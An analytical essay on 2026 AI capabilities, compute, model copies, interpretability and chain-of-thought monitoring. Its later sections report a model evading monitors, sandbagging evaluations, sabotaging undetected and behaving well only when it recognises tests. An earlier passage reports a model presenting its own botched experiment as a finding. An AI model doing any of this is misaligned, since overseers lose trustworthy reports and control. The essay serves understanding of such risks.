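Mathematics tests have the same problem. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored about 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, up from about 5 per cent for the best model in July 2025. The score shows that a model can solve very hard problems with checkable answers. But the test can no longer be used to tell the best models apart, and it doesn't measure whether they can decide which problems are worth solving.

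### Six models at an office job

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the report to 17 November, so the models were current.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which Epoch graded models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the criteria it applies to its own employees. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. They did better at well-defined tasks such as programming and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget,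 so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities.

A model that scores 65 per cent still leaves a person with a lot to do. If a task had ten independent criteria and a model met each of them 65 per cent of the time, it would meet all ten in only 1.3 per cent of attempts. Models also rarely meet every criterion on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects with thousands of scattered files. In June, Fable 5 met more of the benchmark's criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on just 3 per cent of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

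Epoch's trial covers one small employer, and the trial's choice of tasks makes the models look slightly worse than they are. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models master them, the average score could stay low while the models take over more of the work.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best result rose from 2.5 per cent when the index was released to 15.8 per cent for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, although better software around the models contributed to the gain. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could replace the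 freelancers, because somebody has already defined each job and collected the materials.

### Has scale stopped paying?

A long record supports people who expect greater scale to keep improving AI systems. According to Epoch AI, more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance. On this view, GPT-5 changed how computation was used but did not make it less valuable, because post-training, experiments and longer answers all need chips. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead" and that scaling it further would have to wait until the returns from reasoning fell to the same level. The next large runs would then combine both methods.

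LeCun and Marcus still object that the approach itself has a limit. In September 2026 LeCun called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. In their view, a system can become extremely good at predicting text and at tasks it has practised without reliably understanding the world. Failures such as Astra's misread experiment support this view to some extent, because a person who could solve research-level mathematics would be very unlikely to mistake an empty answer for a discovery.

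The philosopher Toby Ord has a different objection, about cost. He expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Growing budgets matter so much because, under the corrected scaling law, halving the reducible part of the loss requires about 49 times the computation. If training compute grows fivefold a year, reaching that level takes two and a half years. If budgets stop growing and only chips improve, compute grows by about 50 per cent a year, and the same improvement takes almost ten years.

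If better methods also cut the computation needed to a third each year, the two periods shrink to about 17 and 31 months. Progress would then take nearly twice as long but would not stop. The threefold gain might decline, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments that use a lot of chips.

LeCun and Marcus could be right that scale alone won't produce general intelligence, but the leading companies also use reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the result. If skill gained on such tasks carries over to work that nobody can check quickly, more computing power should keep improving models across most intellectual work. Otherwise, larger data centres may produce models that keep getting better at mathematics and programming but remain unreliable at managing research.

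Larger data centres therefore tend to yield more capable models. With the method held fixed, more computation reliably lowers the loss, and a larger site also allows more experiments, post-training and thinking time. But a data centre's size poorly predicts how good a particular model will be. A company with better methods can beat a rival with several times the training compute, and nobody has a formula that converts FLOP into the ability to do an unfamiliar job.

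### Is any of this superhuman thought?

The case is strong in parts of mathematics. OpenAI says that Astra helped to solve long-open problems, and few if any individual mathematicians could match its range on FrontierMath. The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be even better evidence. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is a Lean proof, written so that a computer program can check every step. Even after a successful check, mathematicians would have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis, and how to divide the credit would remain an open question.

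The evidence from biology is less impressive. Anthropic asked teams of experts to plan research with Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 but with looser restrictions. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without it. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its minor variations were. It made experts much faster but didn't show them a better way to think about the problem.

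People who use the newest models describe the same unevenness. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual computer work, but still well behind them in important areas. OpenAI's Noam Brown claims that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". This is more plausible than Wang's claim about "every field" because it is limited to some domains.

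Models do best where a computer can check the answer and noticeably worse where success depends on judgement. This gives some reason to doubt the broader claim, because it is what one would expect if their quality of thought were superhuman only for some kinds of work. But checkable work may have come first because it was easiest to train for. The removal of the chart-making task from Epoch's trial, and the sixfold rise on the Remote Labor Index, suggest that models are also improving at work that depends on judgement.

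## What runs inside a large data centre, and could it out-think humanity by number?

Several companies can share one data centre, though the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" suggests a single population inside. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI division), Anthropic and Cursor as tenants of Colossus 2. SpaceXAI and Anthropic sell rival models, so Grok and Claude may be running a few racks apart. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of the older Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

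### Many copies in one site, many sites for one model

No model comes close to filling the memory of such a site. If all of Colossus 2's chips in mid-June were in NVIDIA's standard racks of 72, they filled about 6,100 racks, which held about 115,000 terabytes of fast memory. A model with a trillion weights needs about one terabyte, so the operator can load the same weights many times, and each loaded set of weights can serve hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. Each conversation is a separate copy that works from the fixed weights and its own text, so two copies in neighbouring racks have no access to each other's work unless a program passes text between them.

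Developers also spread their work over many sites. Anthropic had the use of about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). New Carlisle, one of the largest AI data centres in the world at the time, held about 470,000 of them, or 40 per cent. (The total is uncertain, partly because it relies on what OpenAI told its own investors about its competitor.)

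A single training run can use several sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in 2025. Each site works on its own share of the text, and after each step the sites pool their corrections to the weights. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, the corrections come to about 2,000 gigabytes, which take 1.6 seconds to send over a link of 10 terabits per second. That delay is tolerable if a step lasts ten seconds or more and the sites can send corrections while they calculate. Distance adds little to the delay, because light crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in five milliseconds.

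Developers can also make the sites communicate less often. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *DiLoCo* (2023) that groups of chips could train separately for 500 steps before pooling their results, with little or no loss of quality in small models. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines across three continents. That model was tiny compared with frontier models, and nobody has published a similar result for one of those. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because copies of the model at distant sites can attempt the tasks and send back only the text of their attempts.

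### What developers use the chips for

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025. The last column adds what is known about how they, or their parent companies, divide it.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | About half for research and training, half for serving users |
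| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google's cloud business, which also serves Gemini to companies, takes half of Google's AI computing |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Most of the 2025 spending went on research and training |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | About half of Meta's AI chips choose posts and advertisements instead |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Since 2026 SpaceX has rented some capacity to others |

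The five together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, probably less than half of the world's working AI computing. Epoch AI estimates the total at about 16 million if buyers took three months to install their chips, or about 12 million if they took six, in which case the five had roughly half. The rest of the world's AI computing ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' language models, image and video generators, and programs for biology and robotics. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments rather than final training runs.

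Some people suspect that the build-out is too large for any ordinary purpose, and figures on token use give them some support. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the traffic of the world's AI services at about 5 billion tokens a second, counting both input and output. It also calculates that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, about 40 per cent of the world's supply, could handle between 13 and 36 times that traffic if they all served one large open model, depending on the length of the conversations.

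But that calculation assumes the chips do nothing else. About half of OpenAI's were doing research, and the other half served around a billion people, or about 1,150 users per H100-equivalent. The best commercial models probably need far more hardware per token than the open model. Demand is also growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as the capacity to meet it, so most of the apparent surplus would disappear within two or three years. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, they alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

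Rising prices also suggest that chips are scarce. The hourly rent for a GPU rose by about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May, which wouldn't happen if halls full of chips stood idle. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter and approached $45 billion by May. Its spending on computing reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter, so customers' payments can cover most or all of it.

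The suspicion is more reasonable for the chips that companies will install next. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. The chips that manufacturers can make by then would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion at current prices, even if only a fifth of them served paying customers. Prices will fall if supply grows that fast, so the real gap is probably smaller, but revenue from chatbots alone is unlikely to close it. The companies openly tell investors that they are betting on AI doing a large share of paid office work, which is enough to explain the spending without a hidden purpose.

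### The chips that trained GPT-4

Training a model takes so much computation that the same chips can then run an enormous number of copies of it. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a well-known version of this argument in 2023, using GPT-4 as his example:

1. **Speed of the chips.** He took GPT-4's training compute as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, spread over 115 days. That is 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
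2. **Work per token.** He guessed that the model had 500 billion weights. At 2 FLOP per weight, each token takes 10¹² FLOP.
3. **Total output.** Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3 million tokens per second.
4. **Copies.** If each copy writes 10 tokens a second, the chips can run 300,000 of them.

Davidson expected the number to reach millions with GPT-5 and tens of millions with GPT-6, because he assumed that each generation would have ten times as many weights and ten times as much training text as the one before.

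The size of the model cancels out of this argument. Training uses 6 FLOP per weight for each token and writing uses 2, so chips that perform the same number of operations per second in both can write three tokens in the time it takes to train on one:

tokens written per second ≈ 3 × training tokens ÷ training time in seconds

SemiAnalysis' figures for GPT-4 (13 trillion training tokens in about 95 days) imply that the same chips could generate 4.8 million tokens per second, enough for 480,000 copies at Davidson's speed of 10 tokens per second. His answer therefore holds up well, even though his guesses about the model were rough. The weak point is the assumption that chips can do as much arithmetic per second when generating text as when training a model.

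### Why memory and links set the limit

Epoch AI shows what happens instead, using Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights. In 4-bit format the weights take up 500 gigabytes. To calculate one token, the chips have to fetch the weights from memory, and a GB200 rack, which reads 576 terabytes a second, needs 0.87 milliseconds for that. They then have to do it again for the next token, which depends on the one before. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes at least 0.87 seconds of fetching but less than a thousandth of a second of arithmetic. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99.9 per cent of the time. (A mixture-of-experts model can skip some of the fetching for one user, but hardly any when it serves a crowd.)

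Operators get round this by serving hundreds of conversations together, so that one fetch of the weights produces a token for each. But the program also stores intermediate results for every conversation, known as the *KV cache*, and has to read them back for each new token. The cache takes up about 280 megabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and about 4.5 gigabytes for one of 128,000, a plausible length for an agent working through a large set of files. Long conversations therefore fill the memory and make each token slower to produce.

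The links between chips matter because no single chip holds the whole model. At every layer, the chips must exchange partial results before any of them can continue. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 measured runs and found that the racks achieved about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30 per cent of their rated memory speed. It attributes part of the shortfall to traffic between chips.

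Arithmetic does become the limit in some cases. A model processes the user's input all at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic and little fetching, and a rack with enough short conversations (about 870 in theory) has no idle arithmetic units. Agents, however, go back to the same long text at every turn, and Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that more than 95 per cent of it is already in the cache, so the chips don't have to process it again. Memory is therefore the main constraint on agents' work, which now dominates the traffic, according to the same paper.

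FLOP/s is therefore a poor measure of how many agents a chip can run. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used the index to calculate that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. So each unit of computing speed could, on average, run 77 per cent more agents than a year earlier.

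The difference between individual chips can be much larger. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA's GB300 racks can serve about 20 times as many as its older H200 chips, according to the trade site Forkast. The GB300's 8-bit speed per megawatt is only about 1.6 times the H200's, and its faster 4-bit arithmetic would raise that to five times at most. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from memory and links.

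### Copies at a 2026 site

With Epoch AI's figures for the world's Blackwell chips, Davidson's calculation can be repeated for Colossus 2 as it was in June. The table assumes that all 6,100 racks serve a model like Kimi K2.6, each answer has 1,000 tokens, and each copy writes 35 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

| Input per answer | Output of one rack | Copies on the whole site |
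|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 417,000 tokens/s | 73 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 125,000 tokens/s | 22 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 10,400 tokens/s | 1.8 million |

Davidson's method would give about 1 billion copies at the chips' peak speed, because it leaves out the work of reading the input and the limits of memory. The last row may be too low for agents, since it assumes that the chips reprocess all 128,000 tokens for every answer. Forkast's figure for GB300 racks is 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second, which would be 87 million agents across the site's 946 MW. This benchmark result depends heavily on which model the agents use, and an operator would struggle to match it across a whole site.

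A data centre can run fewer copies of the best commercial models. Li and Bye estimate that the memory chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could support about 1.9 billion agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model. For the best models, their figures imply only 33 million to 167 million agents, so each one needs between 11 and 57 times as much hardware. Applying the same ratios to the table gives about 30,000 to 6 million copies of a top model at Colossus 2. The tenants don't devote the whole site to one model, but if they did, a few hundred thousand copies would be a reasonable middle figure.

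A single site in 2026 could therefore run Amodei's "millions of instances", but only with an efficient model or fairly short tasks. His figure of 50 million is too high for a top model at one site, though it is within the range that Li and Bye give for all the chips of those three years.

### How many brains is that?

Altman has claimed that data centres could hold more than half of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028. Intellectual capacity has no agreed unit, but people often compare machines and brains by the number of operations they perform. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith collected the evidence for such a comparison in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy.

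One of his methods counts signals. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals to one another. A cell fires on average between once every ten seconds and once a second, and simulating the effect of one signal at one synapse might take between 1 and 100 FLOP:

- **Low:** 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 signals per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- **High:** 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 signal per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

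Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to do everything a brain does, given the right software. His range spans a factor of ten thousand, and he didn't treat its upper end as a firm limit. He put the chance that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at just under 10 per cent.

Colossus 2 had a peak speed of about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in June. Dividing that by the three estimates of the computation needed to match one human brain (10¹³, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s) gives the equivalent of 220 million, 2.2 million or 22,000 brains. If matching a brain took 10²¹ FLOP/s, the whole site would equal about two.

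Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 add up to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, or 4 × 10²² FLOP/s. About two-thirds of that capacity was added in 2025. If new capacity keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, companies will add 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 83 million in 2027 and 208 million in 2028, bringing the total to about 345 million. The table converts these totals into human-brain equivalents, for comparison with the world's roughly 8 billion people.

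| Chips | If a brain is 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 220 million | 2.2 million | 22,000 |
| World, end of 2025 | 4 billion | 40 million | 400,000 |
| World, end of 2026 (projected) | 11 billion | 110 million | 1.1 million |
| World, end of 2028 (projected) | 68 billion | 680 million | 6.8 million |

On the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power, the chips overtake all human brains combined in 2026. On the central estimate, they reach only about a twelfth of humanity's total by the end of 2028 and, at the same rate of growth, would match it around 2031. On the highest estimate, they would match the brains of a city the size of Hong Kong by the end of 2028. Altman's date holds in this comparison only if a brain performs fewer than about 8.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is towards the low end of the range.

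The other uncertainties, even combined, are small compared with a factor of 10,000. Epoch AI also gives a growth rate of 3.3 times a year for total capacity since 2022. Extending that rate instead would roughly double the 2028 total, to about 1.4 billion brains by the central estimate. Counting realistic utilisation instead of peak speed would cut every figure to about a third. Growth might also slow, since AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

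### Why equal operations don't mean equal thought

Carlsmith estimated how much hardware would be sufficient if someone had the right software. Without a suitable program, even a fast computer doesn't think at all. The chips at Colossus 2 perform the same number of operations per second whether they are proving theorems or recommending videos.

The comparison can also understate what machines can do. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion of its weights for each token, so a copy that writes 35 tokens per second needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is a fifth of the lowest estimate for a brain and less than a four-hundredth of the central one. Yet such a copy can translate a contract or write a short program much faster than nearly anyone. It needs none of the operations that a brain uses for balance, breathing and vision, and it doesn't learn from month to month as a new employee does. The two systems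 use their operations for such different things that neither total measures the quality of the results.

Counting copies of a model instead of brains gives a different answer for the same hardware. In June, Colossus 2 was equal to 2.2 million brains by the central estimate, but it could run 73 million copies of an efficient model on short tasks, or perhaps a few hundred thousand copies of a top model on long ones. Altman may still turn out to be right in some sense that people come to accept, but the arithmetic can't show it because the choice of unit determines the result.

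### Do a million copies add up to a greater intelligence?

A large group of people can be right more often than its individual members because their mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, for example because they learned from the same book, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time.

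Copies of a model have all read the same books. The effect is easy to calculate for numerical estimates, such as the cost of a bridge. If *n* copies each make an estimate, and their errors have a correlation of ρ with one another (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), their average is as accurate as that of this many independent estimates:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The result can't exceed 1/ρ, however large *n* becomes. At a correlation of 0.2, a million copies are worth five independent advisers, and twenty copies are already worth more than four.

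The correlation is probably high. Elliot Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared several hundred models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Copies of one model should agree even more often, although an operator can vary them somewhat by giving each a different role or different documents.

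Shared errors do little harm when a wrong answer is easy to reject. If one attempt in 100,000 finds a proof, a million independent attempts will almost certainly include at least one success, and a program such as Lean can pick it out of the failures. Running many copies helps most on problems like this, and a large site has a real advantage there. But more copies won't help if the proof needs an idea that the model never produces.

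Many jobs also contain steps that have to wait for one another. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, *n* copies finish it faster by this factor:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If 5 per cent of a task must be done in sequence, 1,000 copies of an AI model finish it 19.6 times as fast as one copy, and a million copies finish it 20 times as fast. A two-year drug trial sets the same kind of limit, because it still takes two years however many copies plan it.

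### Experiments with groups of agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 configurations, giving them the same tools and comparable token budgets. On financial analysis, which divides well into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Agents that did not check one another's work also let through many more errors than a coordinated team did.

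Anthropic reported a larger gain in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). On the company's own test of research questions, a lead agent with several assistants outperformed a single agent by 90 per cent. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a related test, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the differences in performance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from more computation rather than from collaboration.

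Two programming experiments from early 2026 show where coordination between AI agents fails. Cursor, one of the tenants at Colossus 2, let agents of equal rank choose tasks from a shared file, with locks to stop two agents from taking the same one. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor did better once it had some agents plan and others carry out the plans, and it kept hundreds running for about a week on a single project, a web browser with more than a million lines of code. The number of lines is a poor measure of the browser's quality, but it does show that the agents could keep working.

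In the other experiment, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude write a C compiler, a program that turns human-written code into machine instructions. For about $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system. At first, the copies divided the work well because there were hundreds of separate tests to pass. But compiling Linux was effectively one enormous test, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini had to work out why they were stuck and redesign the task, using an existing compiler for most of the files so that each copy had different bugs to find.

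These experiments used models that their developers have since replaced, and newer ones may coordinate better. Groups of copies also have advantages over groups of people. An operator can duplicate an agent halfway through a job, including everything it has read so far, and an improvement to the weights reaches every copy at once. A company of a million people needs years to hire and train its staff. But for now, the gains depend mainly on whether the work can be divided and whether someone can check the parts.

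### A workforce by the hour

One copy of an AI model can run 168 hours a week, which matches the hours of 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. On that basis, Li and Bye calculate that their projected chips could support enough top-tier agents to match the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. At Colossus 2 alone, 500,000 copies of a top model would match the hours of 2.1 million people, about as many as Walmart employs.

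There is good evidence that one site can run as many hours of work as a whole workforce, but so far it can match the workforce's output only in some jobs. A million copies of a model could check a million invoices or search for a proof that a computer can verify, and doubling the number of copies would nearly double the work they finish. They would be much less useful for running a company, where decisions depend on one another and every copy could make the same misjudgement. None of the six models that Epoch tested in November met its standard for an employee, and nothing in the experiments suggests that using more of them would have been enough.

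## Would such a system be beyond human understanding or control, and does size decide it?

An AI system can be hard to understand in several ways. People may not know how it works inside, or may be unable to follow its reasoning or tell whether its answers are right. The evidence from 2026 is quite different for each, and most of it has little to do with data centre size.

### Can people see how a model works inside?

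Anyone who has a model's weights can read every number in the file and repeat every calculation, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean. For each token, a model keeps a list of numbers, called a *vector*, which every layer reads and adds to. Researchers try to work out which concepts these vectors represent.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a new method in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their *Jacobian lens* finds the words that a vector inclines the model to write, either immediately or later on:

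1. Calculate how a tiny change to a vector in one layer would alter the model's last layer, at the same token and at every later one.
2. Average the result over many positions in a thousand texts. This removes what is peculiar to one text and leaves the model's general tendency. The average is a table of numbers, J.
3. Multiply any vector h from that layer by J, and convert the product into words as the model itself does at its last layer:

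word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the model's own table for turning a vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities.

The highest-scoring words give a rough description of what the model is working with. When the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens picked up "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model they had trained to write malicious code, the lens picked up "secretly" and "trick".

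These representations also affect what the model does. When the researchers blocked them, Claude still chatted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions", as Anthropic puts it in a summary. In some safety tests the lens picked up "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good behaviour there does not show that it is safe.

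Gurnee and colleagues also used the idea to change a model's behaviour. They trained it to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better in uninterrupted tasks, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement.

The lens still can't read most of the features that a model represents, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The basic version finds only concepts that fit into a single token. It also lists concepts without showing how the model got from one to the next, so an inspector who saw "reward" and "bias" would know what to investigate but not what the model had calculated. An inspector who saw nothing suspicious couldn't rule out a problem.

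Building a smaller data centre wouldn't make the system much easier to understand. Researchers can't fully explain even models with a few billion weights, which run on a laptop.

### Can people follow its reasoning?

Developers use other AI models to check a reasoning model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps it writes out, for signs of misbehaviour. This works because an ordinary language model can do only a fixed number of steps, one per layer, before producing each token. A long argument therefore has to pass through the written text, where a monitor can see it.

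OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model's documentation, which calls the change "a substantial decrease".

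OpenAI also reports some reassuring results. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests that the model can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. The evasion also occurred mostly in tests where OpenAI had asked for it. Without such prompting, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

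That last figure is hard to interpret if the flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor flagged 90 of them. If Astra received 45 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times under an equally good monitor, or 100 times under one that now missed more than half. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better behaved, including tests of whether it stays within its authorised scope, so better behaviour probably accounts for much of the fall. But if the monitor is also getting worse, the number of flags is a poor measure of how much the model has improved.

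The design of the model could make this problem much bigger. Fortune (2026) reports alarm among safety experts at OpenAI's use of *looped transformers* in Astra. A looped model passes its vectors through the same layers several times before it writes a token. A model that loops ten times through 100 layers can do 1,000 steps of work before each token, and none of those steps appear as text. The experts mainly worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

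Loops make a model more efficient, so a company that gave them up to meet such a standard might fall behind. Although nobody knows how to build a capable model whose weights people can understand, developers do know how to build one that reasons mostly in text, so the second kind of incomprehensibility is partly a choice.

### Can people check its results?

People can often check an answer that they couldn't have found. Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,633 by trying primes in order takes 24 divisions, but checking that 89 and 97 are correct takes one multiplication. The gap is far larger for proofs. If a proof has 50 steps, with ten plausible moves at each, a blind search has 10⁵⁰ routes to explore, but a reader with the finished proof has only 50 steps to check.

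With Lean, a programming language for proofs, even the checking is done by computer. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks each step against basic axioms. Programmers have written separate versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. The kernel doesn't use a language model, so it doesn't matter how the proof was produced or whether its author was trying to cheat.

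The Riemann proof that Alpöge made with Claude is the most extreme example so far. He released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, a day before Wang's post, the proof passed its check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declares "full confidence" in it for four reasons. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

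1. Experts in number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several separate checkers accepted every step of the proof.

The comparison with Mathlib's vetted statement settled whether Alpöge had proved the right theorem, which some later press reports still treated as open.

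The proof is almost certainly correct, but at first nobody understood it, including Alpöge, who released it. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, he chose the approach and Claude then "far outpaced" him. He warned that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense". The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it are "now clearly two quite different things". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to publish a proof without fully understanding it.

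People are starting to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with a lot of help from AI. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, some colleagues and Claude published a version of the code with 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the new one takes an hour or two on an ordinary one. It also reports that Claude wrote all of the new code and that no mathematician had yet read it through. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has set out the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. There are also two much longer expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI did much of the writing and no independent person has reviewed either in full.

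Around early December, no journal had published a complete account of the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis for human readers, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hadn't decided what to do. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

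Other results are harder to check. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster published a paper on the Navier–Stokes equations on the same day, but its proof depends on a numerical certificate that outsiders were still waiting for in late November. In October OpenAI had published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. At two weeks per manuscript, one specialist would need about 28 years to referee them all. OpenAI had run into the same difficulty in February with ten research-level problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that correctness in such cases "is hard to establish without expert review". For a set of results in August, people at the company helped put the proofs into Lean and took responsibility for their correctness, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and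 theoretical computer science*.

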